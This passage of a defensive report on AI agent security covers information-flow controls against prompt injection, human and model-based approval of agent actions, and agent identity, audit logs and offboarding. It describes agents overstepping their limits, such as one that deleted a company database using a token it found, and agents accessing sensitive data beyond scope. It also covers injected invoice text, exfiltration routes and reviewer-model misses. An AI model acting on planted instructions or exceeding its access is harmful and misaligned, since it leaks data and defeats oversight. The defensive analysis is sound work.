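A separate language model reads the invoices and does the comparing, but it can't call tools or change the program. If an invoice contains an instruction to email the contracts elsewhere, that instruction never reaches the planning model. It might affect the wording of the summary, but it can't add a step that opens the contracts.

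An interpreter runs the program line by line and records which data each value came from. It applies the company's rules whenever the program calls a tool. Suppose Amara, Ben and Carla may read the invoices, but only Amara and Ben may read the purchase orders. The summary draws on both, so the interpreter lets the agent send it to Ben but not to Carla. If the program had also used a contract that only Amara may read, the interpreter would have blocked the message to Ben too.

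It can apply rules to the recipient in the same way. Amara named Ben in her request, so the program can use his address. If a program took the address from an invoice, a rule could block it from sending anything confidential there.

Checking each action helps prevent leaks that can still happen when an agent is isolated from the rest of a computer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an isolated agent may send mail, an attacker can still get data out in a plausible-looking email. CaMeL checks where the email's contents came from, so it doesn't have to recognise a suspicious message.

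Like a capability system, CaMeL can't stop text in an invoice from causing a false summary. It works best when the planning model can predict the steps. For example, if the model writes a program that doesn't allow for a missing order number, the program will have no instruction to look for the number.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the choice of Python. Python programs can jump to other code when an error occurs and can inspect or alter parts of themselves, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go. Suppose the program stops with an error, before sending its summary, whenever an invoice exceeds $5,000. Anyone who notices that the summary is missing learns something about the amount, even though the program sent no data. With a stricter language, software could check for some of these leaks before the program runs.

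Adopting CaMeL means rebuilding the agent around it. Shi and colleagues, whose own system, Progent, competes with CaMeL, point out that Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL changes the agent's internal design and affects how well it completes tasks. Having to follow a fixed program limits an agent less in routine work, such as matching invoices, than in open-ended research.

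### Later work on information flow

Much of the later work, which Zhou and Zhang review, tries to keep this protection while giving agents more freedom. Fides labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness, and tracks the labels through the agent's usual cycle of choosing a step and reading the result. Trusted code around each tool assigns the labels, so someone must decide beforehand which sources are secret and which are reliable.

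Labels tend to accumulate. If the agent includes one confidential figure in a long report, the whole report becomes confidential, and soon the agent can't send anything. Companies therefore need controlled exceptions. One kind lets the agent release restricted data in an approved form, such as telling a supplier that its invoice didn't match without revealing the purchase order. Another lets the agent use less trustworthy data in a protected decision, for example after Amara has confirmed an order number from an old email.

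In earlier designs, an agent may stop when the rules block a step, which limits its usefulness. Two designs from 2026 address this. Prudentia gives the planning model the rules and labels in advance so that it can look for a route that needs fewer exceptions. APPA uses isolated branches and controlled recovery so that work can continue after a blocked step.

Other designs track data across tasks or between agents. GAAP keeps a history of what an agent has disclosed over several tasks, which matters if the agent might reveal half of a secret in one task and half in another. Multi-CaMeL lets agents exchange trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so text from an invoice doesn't become an instruction when one agent passes it to another.

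LLMbda has the strongest mathematical result in this group. It describes agents' conversations and generated code formally, and gives computer-checked proofs about how far changes in protected inputs can affect what an outsider observes. The proofs hold for the formal model, so a company would still have to show that its own agent behaves like the model.

### Wrong rules, wrong descriptions and unchecked routes

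An exact check still gives wrong results if the rule is wrong. For example, the company might try to limit mail to colleagues by searching each address for "@company.example", but that search would also accept eve@company.example.attacker.net, which belongs to someone else. Hand-written rules stopped every ASB attack in Shi and colleagues' tests, but the people who wrote them knew which attacks to expect. A clerk who writes rules alongside other work may write worse ones than a language model would.

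The checks also rely on accurate tool descriptions. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. A description can also become outdated. If the supplier of a scanning tool starts sending documents to another company for processing, the tool keeps its name and inputs, so the old rule still allows it. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" that list what each tool may read, change and send, and to whom. Someone would have to update these whenever a tool changed, which is difficult when an outside company runs it.

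Every route to the mail system or the documents must pass through the check. Coding agents usually have a tool for running commands, and a command can often write a file or contact a website without the tools made for that. Progent can run as a separate program that relays an agent's requests, which requires no changes to the agent, but tools built into the agent can then bypass it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in a file, so a rule about its approved tools would have helped only if it also covered that route.

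A company can close some of these routes by placing checks below the level of tool calls. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes ceLLMate, which intercepts the web requests that a browser sends, and AgentBound, which confines the programs that provide an agent's tools. But a browser's request may contain only a web address and some form data, so someone has to work out which requests send a message or buy a scanner before writing rules about them.

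## Human approval of agent actions

Progent and MiniScope can ask a person before they give an agent more access. Many products rely much more on approval. They give an agent broad access and have it ask before it acts. Whether that is safe depends on how people respond.

### When the person decides

Zhou and Zhang define an approval as a user's or reviewer's explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands a grant. Amara could also decide earlier, when she connects the agent, or check its work afterwards.

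| Decision | What Amara sees | What she can catch | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent at connection | A list of scopes, once | A request for permission to release payments | Misuse of any permission she grants |
| Approval of one action | "Send this message to Ben?" | A message to a stranger | A wrong total, unless she checks the invoices |
| Approval of a policy | "The agent may write only to Ben" | Messages to anyone else, even while she is at lunch | Harm that no rule covers |
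| Review afterwards | The sent summary and the agent's log | A wrong total, if she finds it before anyone pays | Nothing in principle, but she can't recall a contract from a stranger |

A user has the least information when she gives consent while connecting the agent, because it hasn't done anything yet. Reviewing its actions afterwards gives her the most information and is a good choice for actions she can undo. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners cared about whether they could undo an action and work out later what had happened, as well as whether they had allowed it.

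### The argument for a person in the loop

If the agent has to ask Amara before every action, it can do only what she approves. Her company could then let it use her whole account and skip the days of work needed to narrow its access. This argument holds only if the agent asks at the right moment and Amara sees what will happen, has time to judge, and is willing to refuse.

Agents don't always ask at the right moment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked before running commands or changing files, but it could read files without asking. If Amara's agent worked this way, it could read the contracts without her knowledge, and she could stop a leak only when it tried to send them. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They found that ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered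 by a permission policy, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they couldn't set any permission policy.

Software can also wrongly apply an approval to a later request. Suppose Amara approves a message to Ben, the connection fails, and the agent tries again with different text. If the software tied her approval to sending a message rather than to the text she saw, the new text goes out without her seeing it. *Janus* (2026), a system for keeping verifiable records of what agents do, had a similar flaw, which its developers found while building their evaluation. Its audit had missed the problem because it checked each decision in isolation, and each one passed. To prevent this, an approval has to apply only to the exact proposal the person saw. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, which ties each approval to a standard description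 of one operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only an operation that matches the description.

### What the prompt shows

Many permission prompts don't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a programmer who approves "python3 setup.py" is agreeing to run whatever code is in that file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products only ask "Allow this action?" with no context.

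A prompt asking Amara to approve an email should name the recipient and show the message and any attachments. It may also need to show the agent's earlier actions, because the agent could paste a contract it was allowed to read into an email it was allowed to send. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links the current request to those earlier actions and shows their combined effect. Amara would then see that the email would give one supplier's prices to another.

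### A day of prompts

South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and warns that they will start approving by reflex. Even a modest number of agents can produce a lot of prompts. Suppose Amara runs four agents, each does five tasks a day, and each task needs ten approvals:

4 × 5 × 10 = 200 prompts a day

Over an eight-hour day, that is one every 2 minutes and 24 seconds.

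In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took an average of 142 seconds to deal with 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed, Amara's 200 prompts would take 26 minutes, not counting the time she loses getting back to her own work. But people may have needed more than 8 seconds to check each request properly. If a proper check took a minute, she would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes a day on approvals, and might be better off matching the invoices herself.

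One way to reduce the number of approval prompts is to let the agent act freely in a sandbox, an isolated area where its mistakes can't affect anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The same reduction would leave Amara with 32 prompts, or about 4 minutes' work. Sandboxing suits programming better than office work, though, because an email has to leave the sandbox to be useful.

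### How often people refuse

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which is better evidence that they are willing to say no to an agent, though some of those rejections are probably about taste, since there are many ways to write a program.

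Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 incidents. The paper attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop judging requests because there are too many of them. The incident reports don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people seldom report a session in which nothing went wrong.

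To test whether people notice bad requests, Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replace the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose one in 1,000 of Amara's prompts is harmful. At 200 prompts a day over 250 working days, she would see 50 harmful requests a year. If she did as well as the average tester, she would stop about seven and approve the other 43. She might do worse, since she would reach her 50th prompt two hours into each day. Removing the agent's permission to write to strangers would stop every request that depended on outside mail, whether or not she was paying attention.

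The testers may have been less careful than Amara would be. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check. But 13.6% is so low that people could do several times better in real life and still miss many dangerous commands.

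Yan's study had more encouraging results. She showed participants who didn't work in software a simulated day in which an assistant took 18 actions, 11 of them necessary for the user's requests and seven that went beyond them. Among the 34 people who had to approve every action, 94% of the necessary actions went ahead and 60% of the excessive ones were refused, so they could evidently tell the difference much of the time. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language. More than a third of the prompts called for a refusal, which gave participants reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a long run of harmless ones.

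Even so, participants approved 40% of the excessive actions. Some of these were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. Excluding that call, they approved 32%. About a third let the assistant read private messages or permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found signs that users pay attention again after an agent fails, but did not establish how reliable or lasting this effect is. The effect would be little help against the planted invoice instruction, because an agent that quietly emails the contracts and then finishes its summary doesn't appear to have failed.

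Human approval can work well for rare, important actions that the approval prompt describes clearly. If Amara's agent had to change a supplier's bank details, it would make sense for it to stop and ask her, and she could phone the supplier before answering. She couldn't make such a call 200 times a day, so human approval doesn't make broad permissions acceptable in general.

### Companies are asking for approval less often

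*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. A company that stopped approving meeting invitations but kept approving payments would count towards this figure. The article's summary says that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, which makes it sound as though they had abandoned approval altogether. About three in ten respondents would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system without anyone checking its work.

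In a JumpCloud survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and US, reported by ITPro, a quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. Companies may have relaxed their rules, or the later sample may have included more companies that had never had such rules. The figures also don't show what replaced the review. A company that dropped an approval prompt nobody read and removed the agent's access to payments would be safer than before.

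### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's replacement for manual approval, auto mode, has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps. In auto mode, a second language model reviews the actions that could do real damage. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's text. If the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

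Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. It also seems to do better than manual approval in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some may switch to manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

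In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the reviewing model works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it.

In earlier tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. If Amara told her agent to sort out a blurred invoice, a reviewer might likewise treat that as permission to send it to an outside scanning service. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

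### Approving a purpose

Amara could approve what she wants done and let software work out which permissions that requires. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can write that the agent may read her calendar for July. A language model turns this into a formal permission, which she can edit before it takes effect. If the agent later needs access that the permission doesn't cover, the system blocks it and shows her what is missing.

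*PAuth* leaves out the separate permission step. When a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the request itself authorises that transfer and nothing else. The bank receives a description of the call it should expect, along with evidence of where each value came from, so it can reject a transfer of $200 or a payment to someone else. Banks and other services would have to change their systems to make these checks.

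Approving a purpose gives Amara one meaningful decision instead of ten trivial ones, but she has to notice if the software has misunderstood her. Permissions can also overlap. In an example from *AC4A*, two calendar permissions cover some of the same access, so if the user removes one, the agent may keep that access through the other. The user has to keep track of these overlaps herself.

### Asking on another device

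An agent can also ask only about risky actions and send those requests to the user's phone. An agent that controls Amara's browser might be able to click "approve" there, but it can't do so on a phone it has no access to. OpenID's CIBA standard supports this arrangement. The agent asks the authorization server for permission, the server contacts Amara's phone, and the agent gets a token only if she agrees.

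European payment rules show how to make such an approval specific. When a customer pays online, her bank generally has to show her the amount and the payee, and the code that approves the payment stops working if either changes. Amara's phone could likewise show the supplier's name and new account number before her agent changed a record.

Users can tire of approval requests and accept one they should reject, even when the requests go to a separate device. In 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone, and the contractor eventually accepted one. Limiting how many requests an agent may send would help.

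Someone also has to decide which actions are risky. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* reported in May 2026 that no product yet adjusted its approval prompts to the risk of each action, although auto mode now does something similar. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to a person through Slack. He dropped it when auto mode arrived, and now often runs three or four sessions at once. He still reviews actions that affect other teams.

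### Rules that users write once

A reusable rule should save Amara from answering the same question repeatedly. Yan tested this with 35 participants, who each set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% among participants who decided on each action individually. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked, not because of a careless "allow" rule.

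It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but the study didn't test that. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

The four categories were also very broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked a taxi the user had requested. This breadth doesn't explain why only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for private data, where it would have blocked nothing useful. But participants couldn't know what "never" would block when they wrote their rules.

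Programmers often give agents standing permissions that are too broad. Anthropic found that almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were very broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Yan suggests letting the software propose narrower rules based on past decisions. After Amara had approved several messages to Ben, the software could offer to allow messages to him and keep asking about new recipients.

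### Predicting what the user would decide

Software could also answer approval requests for Amara. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a model trained to predict whether a user would share a piece of data, based partly on that user's earlier decisions. Such decisions depend heavily on context. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports that people planning a trip readily let the assistant check the weather but resisted when it tried to fetch passport scans.

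The article also quotes a warning about "permission drift", in which an attacker plants text in a document to gradually change which data the system treats as necessary. Planted text wouldn't change a fixed rule about who may receive a passport scan.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the record-keeping system of the same name, presents a platform for comparing ways to involve users in permission decisions. The platform first applies any standing rules, then passes undecided actions to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. Brigham and colleagues compared six assistants in three scenarios and found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, that AI help could make decisions less demanding, and that no assistant was best in every situation.

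One of their examples shows why prediction has limits. Someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and only the user knows whether the sender is a cousin or a stranger. Yan notes another problem in the Janus results, where an assistant turned one decision into a broader rule that didn't suit a later case. If Amara approves sending an invoice summary to Ben, an assistant might then treat Ben as allowed to receive anything from her account, including a colleague's complaint about him.

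Brigham and colleagues used three simulated users, so their results can't show how tired or distracted people would respond. Their model does include permission fatigue, which is better than assuming that everyone reads every prompt.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. Under the article, they should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The necessary measures depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

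Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. But when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

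Matching invoices isn't on the list, so Article 14 probably won't apply to Amara's agent. If her company used the same software to rank job applicants, Article 14 probably would apply. If a reviewer then approved every ranking without reading it, those approvals would be poor evidence of effective oversight.

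## Owners, records, reviews and removal

An approval may cover a single action, but the account an agent works through can stay open for years. The personnel office knows when employees arrive, change jobs and leave because the company needs this information to run payroll, and the people who manage accounts can use it too. An agent isn't on the payroll, so it can start work, take on new duties and fall out of use without anything prompting the company to update its account.

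South suggests that SCIM can help. This standard lets a company's central directory create, update and close accounts in other services. SCIM can pass on the decision to close an agent's account, but someone still has to make that decision.

### Registering the agent

A new employee gets an account after one person requests it and another approves. This check often fails for agents because an employee can set one up in minutes and run it through an existing account. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, raised related problems: agents may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and people can copy them in large numbers. NIST's *Back to the Future* adds that agents running on employees' own computers are hard to manage from a central register.

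The company can instead require a register entry before it issues the agent a credential. Suppose it now wants the invoice agent to correct supplier records too. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Account | invoice-agent |
| Owner | Carla, who manages the finance team's software; Ben is her deputy |
| Purpose | Match invoices with purchase orders, correct supplier records, and mail summaries to the clerk's manager |
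| Outer limit | May read finance documents and write to colleagues; may change a supplier record with a manager's approval; may never release a payment |
| Software | The language model, its version and the agent's tools |
| End date | 31 March 2027, unless Carla renews it |

The company registers the program once and gives each run its own number so that people can tell which run changed a record.

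### An owner, a purpose and an end date

An agent can't answer for its actions as Amara can for hers, so it needs an owner who can explain what it is for and switch it off. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 15% of organisations in the CSA's survey for Aembit were unsure who was responsible when an agent did something unintended. One owner with a deputy is usually better than a whole team, which can cover holidays but whose members may each assume that a colleague is paying attention.

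The stated purpose, like a job title, helps reviewers judge which permissions an agent needs. "Finance automation" would justify almost any permission, but a reviewer who read Carla's entry would immediately question permission to release payments.

The end date matters because no resignation will prompt the company to close an agent's account. If everyone forgets about the invoice agent, its account still closes in March. But a useful agent may stop working on the busiest night of the month, so the company should warn Carla two weeks ahead and disable the account for a while before deleting it. Each run's credentials should expire much sooner. NIST notes that short-lived agents are common, but that not everyone who runs them realises their credentials should be short-lived too.

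### Did Amara or the agent change the record?

Suppose a supplier complains in January that a payment never arrived. Someone has replaced its bank account number, and the supplier system's log contains this line:

```
2026-12-08 10:14:07  amara  supplier-311  bank account changed
```

Amara may have typed the new number, honestly or dishonestly, or asked the agent to enter it. Or the agent may have copied it from a forged invoice without her knowledge. If the agent used her login, the supplier system received a valid request from "amara" in all three cases and wrote the same line. That line can't show which case occurred, because the system never received that information.

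Other evidence might show whether Amara or her agent made a change. Forty changes in one minute would suggest software, but either of them could have made a single change. An agent in Amara's browser also shares her computer, network address and session, so those details don't distinguish the two. The agent may keep its own log, but the log may be incomplete, so a change missing from it could still be the agent's.

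This uncertainty lets a dishonest clerk blame the agent and leaves an honest one unable to clear her name. NIST warns that agents running commands with a user's authorization undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if that person denies it.

A log entry that could settle the matter would look more like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-08T10:14:07Z",
  "action": "change bank account",
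  "resource": "supplier-311",
  "user": "amara",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "instance": "run-4821",
  "task": "T-907: correct supplier-311's details",
  "approval": "A-388: ben, 10:12:40, this exact change",
  "rule": "supplier-bank-change, version 3",
  "result": "allowed"
}
```

This entry shows that run 4821 made the change while working for Amara and that Ben approved it. The rule's version number matters because the company may have rewritten the rule by January. The entry doesn't show where the agent got the new number, but an investigator can use the run number to look up which documents the run opened, which may include the forged invoice.

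The supplier system, or a gateway in front of it, should write the entry. It can take the names of the user and the agent from a signed token, and the approval and rule from the program that checked the request. If the agent supplied these details, the entry would only record what the agent reported.

Giving agents their own identities also makes entries about people more reliable. An entry that names only Amara is good evidence that she made the change herself, but only if no agent can use her login.

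The agent must not be able to edit the log. NIST calls for a tamper-evident record in its design principles for agent identity, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. One method is to include in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so the company should regularly store the latest one somewhere else.

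The organisation also has to keep the log long enough. The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep their logs for at least six months. The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, but six months is a sensible minimum for it too, because this fraud was discovered only when the supplier asked for its overdue payment.

### One agent on both sides of a payment

As described earlier, an agent with both Ben's and Amara's credentials can get around the rule that different people must request and release a payment. The rule can also fail when the agent has no permission to do either.

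Suppose Ben asks the invoice agent to draft a payment request. The agent copies a forged account number from an invoice, and Ben submits the request. Amara then asks the same agent whether the payment is correct. The agent compares the request with the same invoice and reports that they match, so she releases the money. The payment system correctly records that one person submitted the payment and another released it, but neither checked the account number.

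If Ben and Amara each missed one forgery in ten (an invented rate) and their mistakes were independent, they would both miss one in 100. If both accept what the agent tells them and the agent misses forgeries at the same rate, the company pays one in ten, so the second person adds almost no protection.

The payment system should therefore compare the agents involved as well as the people:

user(request) ≠ user(release)

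agents(request) ∩ agents(release) = ∅

The second condition is that no agent may take part in both steps. The system can check this only if both log entries name any agent involved. Even then, two different agents built on the same language model may both accept the same forged invoice. For a large payment, Amara should check the account number against one the company got directly from the supplier.

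There is little evidence on how often this happens. In October, Delinea (2026), which sells identity security, published a survey of 1,000 senior finance and finance-technology leaders in the US and UK, 879 of whom used AI in critical business applications. Its press release reports that "a sizable share" had seen AI-related conflicts between duties, but gives no number. Only 46% continuously monitored the combined risk of access across several applications, where such conflicts are easiest to miss.

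### Reviews when the agent changes

A manager might review Amara's permissions twice a year. That works well enough because her job changes slowly, and a transfer should prompt an update. But an agent can change in an afternoon if someone gives it a new language model or connects it to another tool. Kantara calls one version of this problem "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities grow while its authorization and the company's trust in it stay the same.

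The company should review an agent's access whenever its model, tools, purpose or owner changes, in addition to any scheduled reviews. The reviewer needs to see which permissions the agent has used. If the agent holds eight permissions and has used three in the past 90 days, Carla should have to justify the other five. Some may be for year-end work, but the company can remove those and grant them again in December.

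Sophos, a security company, reports that only 34% of organisations regularly audit or rotate service accounts and other non-human identities. The figure covers conventional software as well as agents, and combines reviewing accounts with replacing their credentials. In Delinea's finance survey, 25% of respondents had left audit findings about access in general unresolved for three years or more.

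### When the owner leaves

If Carla leaves, the company disables her account, but the invoice agent has its own account and keeps working. This is a disadvantage of separate identities, since an agent that used Carla's login would normally stop when she left. Delinea's finance survey found agents that had outlasted the people who deployed them, again at "a sizable share" of organisations.

The company can add a step to its leaving procedure that lists every agent Carla owns. Ben, her deputy, takes them over for two weeks. The company then disables any agent that nobody has permanently accepted.

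Removing an agent takes more than deleting its name from the directory:

1. Disable the account so that the agent can't get new tokens.
2. Revoke its existing tokens and stop any run in progress.
3. Cancel any keys that outside services have issued to it, and delete stored copies.
4. Remove its schedules and any accounts it created for helper agents.
5. Keep its logs and register entry, and never give its name to another agent.

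Companies can easily overlook the need to end an agent's session after revoking its credentials. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but take longer to end the session, and the agent may keep operating in the meantime.

An agent's memory can cause similar problems. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security flaws, ranks identity and privilege abuse third in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025. It describes an agent that keeps a credential from an administrator's task and later uses it for someone with fewer permissions. It also warns about checking permission only at the start of a long task, and about agents that trust a new agent because it claims to be an internal helper. OWASP recommends short-lived permissions for each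 task, separate memory for each session, a fresh check before each privileged step, and human approval before an agent gains more privileges.

### What companies do in practice

Three surveys cover parts of this cycle, and companies that sell identity products paid for all of them.

The Cloud Security Alliance ran a survey for Oasis in August and September 2025, with 383 responses from IT and security professionals. Oasis helped write the questions. The Alliance's report, *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), states that 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. Some of those without one may apply their general rules for service accounts instead. Only 14% fully automated the creation and removal of these identities, while 27% did it entirely by hand.

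A year later, Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that used AI and had at least 500 employees. It found that 99.7% of organisations had a formal policy on which data AI could access. This is consistent with the Oasis survey, because a policy on data access may not cover who closes an account.

In the same Delinea survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Amara also keeps her permissions when she logs out, but she will need them again tomorrow, while the agent may have finished its only task.

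Delinea also reports that 87% of IT leaders said an AI tool or agent had gone beyond its intended scope and accessed sensitive data in the past year. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that about three quarters of those leaders had confirmed it, which would be roughly 65% of the whole sample. Only 19% noticed the latest case as it happened, and 55% took a day or longer. The press release says that fewer than one in five "can detect" a violation as it happens, but a company that missed its latest case might still have caught others.

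The Cloud Security Alliance conducted the third survey in September and October 2025 for Strata, which helped write the questions, and received 285 responses. In it, 84% of organisations doubted they could pass a compliance audit of agents' behaviour or access (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Only 40% had agents in production (Cloud Security Alliance, *Securing Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026), so many of the doubters were probably thinking about pilots or plans. In Delinea's finance survey, 95% of respondents were confident that their access controls in general would withstand an external audit, but 26% had audit findings that recurred in consecutive years, so confidence seems to be a poor guide to the state of the controls.

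Answers about record-keeping are more useful. In the Strata survey, 21% of organisations had a real-time register of their agents and another 32% had records that weren't real-time. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all their environments. In Delinea's September survey, 36% of IT leaders could always trace sensitive AI access to the person who authorised it. In an earlier Delinea survey (2026) of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, published in March, 80% of organisations couldn't always understand why a non-human account had performed a privileged action. A company that fails once in 1,000 cases doesn't meet the standard of "always", but fraud investigations tend to concern such unusual cases.

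### What agent-account products do

According to its preview documentation, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own type of identity in an organization's directory. Administrators create these identities from a shared template called a blueprint, so they can apply one rule to every agent of the same kind. Each agent needs a sponsor, who is responsible for its purpose and continued access, while a separate technical owner can manage its settings. Access can expire unless the sponsor asks for an extension. If the sponsor leaves, the role passes to the sponsor's manager, who may never have heard of the agent.

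Okta's directory also registers agents and assigns them human owners. For agents shared by several users, Amazon's AgentCore Identity stores each user's tokens for outside services under the combination of that user and that agent, so an agent working for Amara shouldn't receive Ben's token.

These features cover much of the account's life, but companies may not use them well. For example, the person named in a required sponsor field may never look at the agent. The products also can't close an account they don't track, such as one an employee opened with an outside service.

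### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST has not yet published a practice guide for agent accounts. Its February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. Under these principles, according to Biometric Update, each agent should have its own identity that the company can trace to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy every principle.

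In mid-November, the web page for NIST's project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments", and this appears to be unchanged in December. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) NIST has published a summary of the responses and is taking further comments on a rolling basis. The planned guide will include example systems built with commercial products. In September, NIST (2026) finished separate guidelines on protecting tokens. A company that wants to manage agents' accounts now can use those guidelines along with NIST's existing catalogue of account controls. It should distrust any product advertised as meeting NIST's standard for agent accounts, since the guide isn't finished.

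### Does registration drive people to unregistered tools?

If registering an agent is tedious, employees may use a personal account or a browser agent instead, and the company will know even less about what happens to its data. Delinea's September survey gives some support for this worry, as 76% of employees outside IT said they had at some point bypassed the required approval process for using AI. Clubic reports that 48% always or regularly accessed company data through AI without formal approval.

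These figures show that people avoid approval, but not that registration causes this, because Delinea didn't compare companies that require registration with those that don't. Deadlines may be part of the explanation, since 60% of employees had felt pressured to use AI with sensitive data even when unsure it was allowed.

Still, the objection is a good reason to make registration quick. To take another invented example, suppose employees start 100 agents. If registration takes three weeks, perhaps 30 are registered, but if it takes two minutes, perhaps 90 are. With the quicker process, the company knows less about each agent but can find three times as many. NIST makes a similar point about consumers' agents, saying that people will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure way is the easy way.

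If an agent only reads Amara's own documents, she should be able to register it by giving its name and purpose. The form could make her the owner and set an end date 30 days away. A person would need to review the request only if the agent could write to outsiders, change supplier records or handle money.

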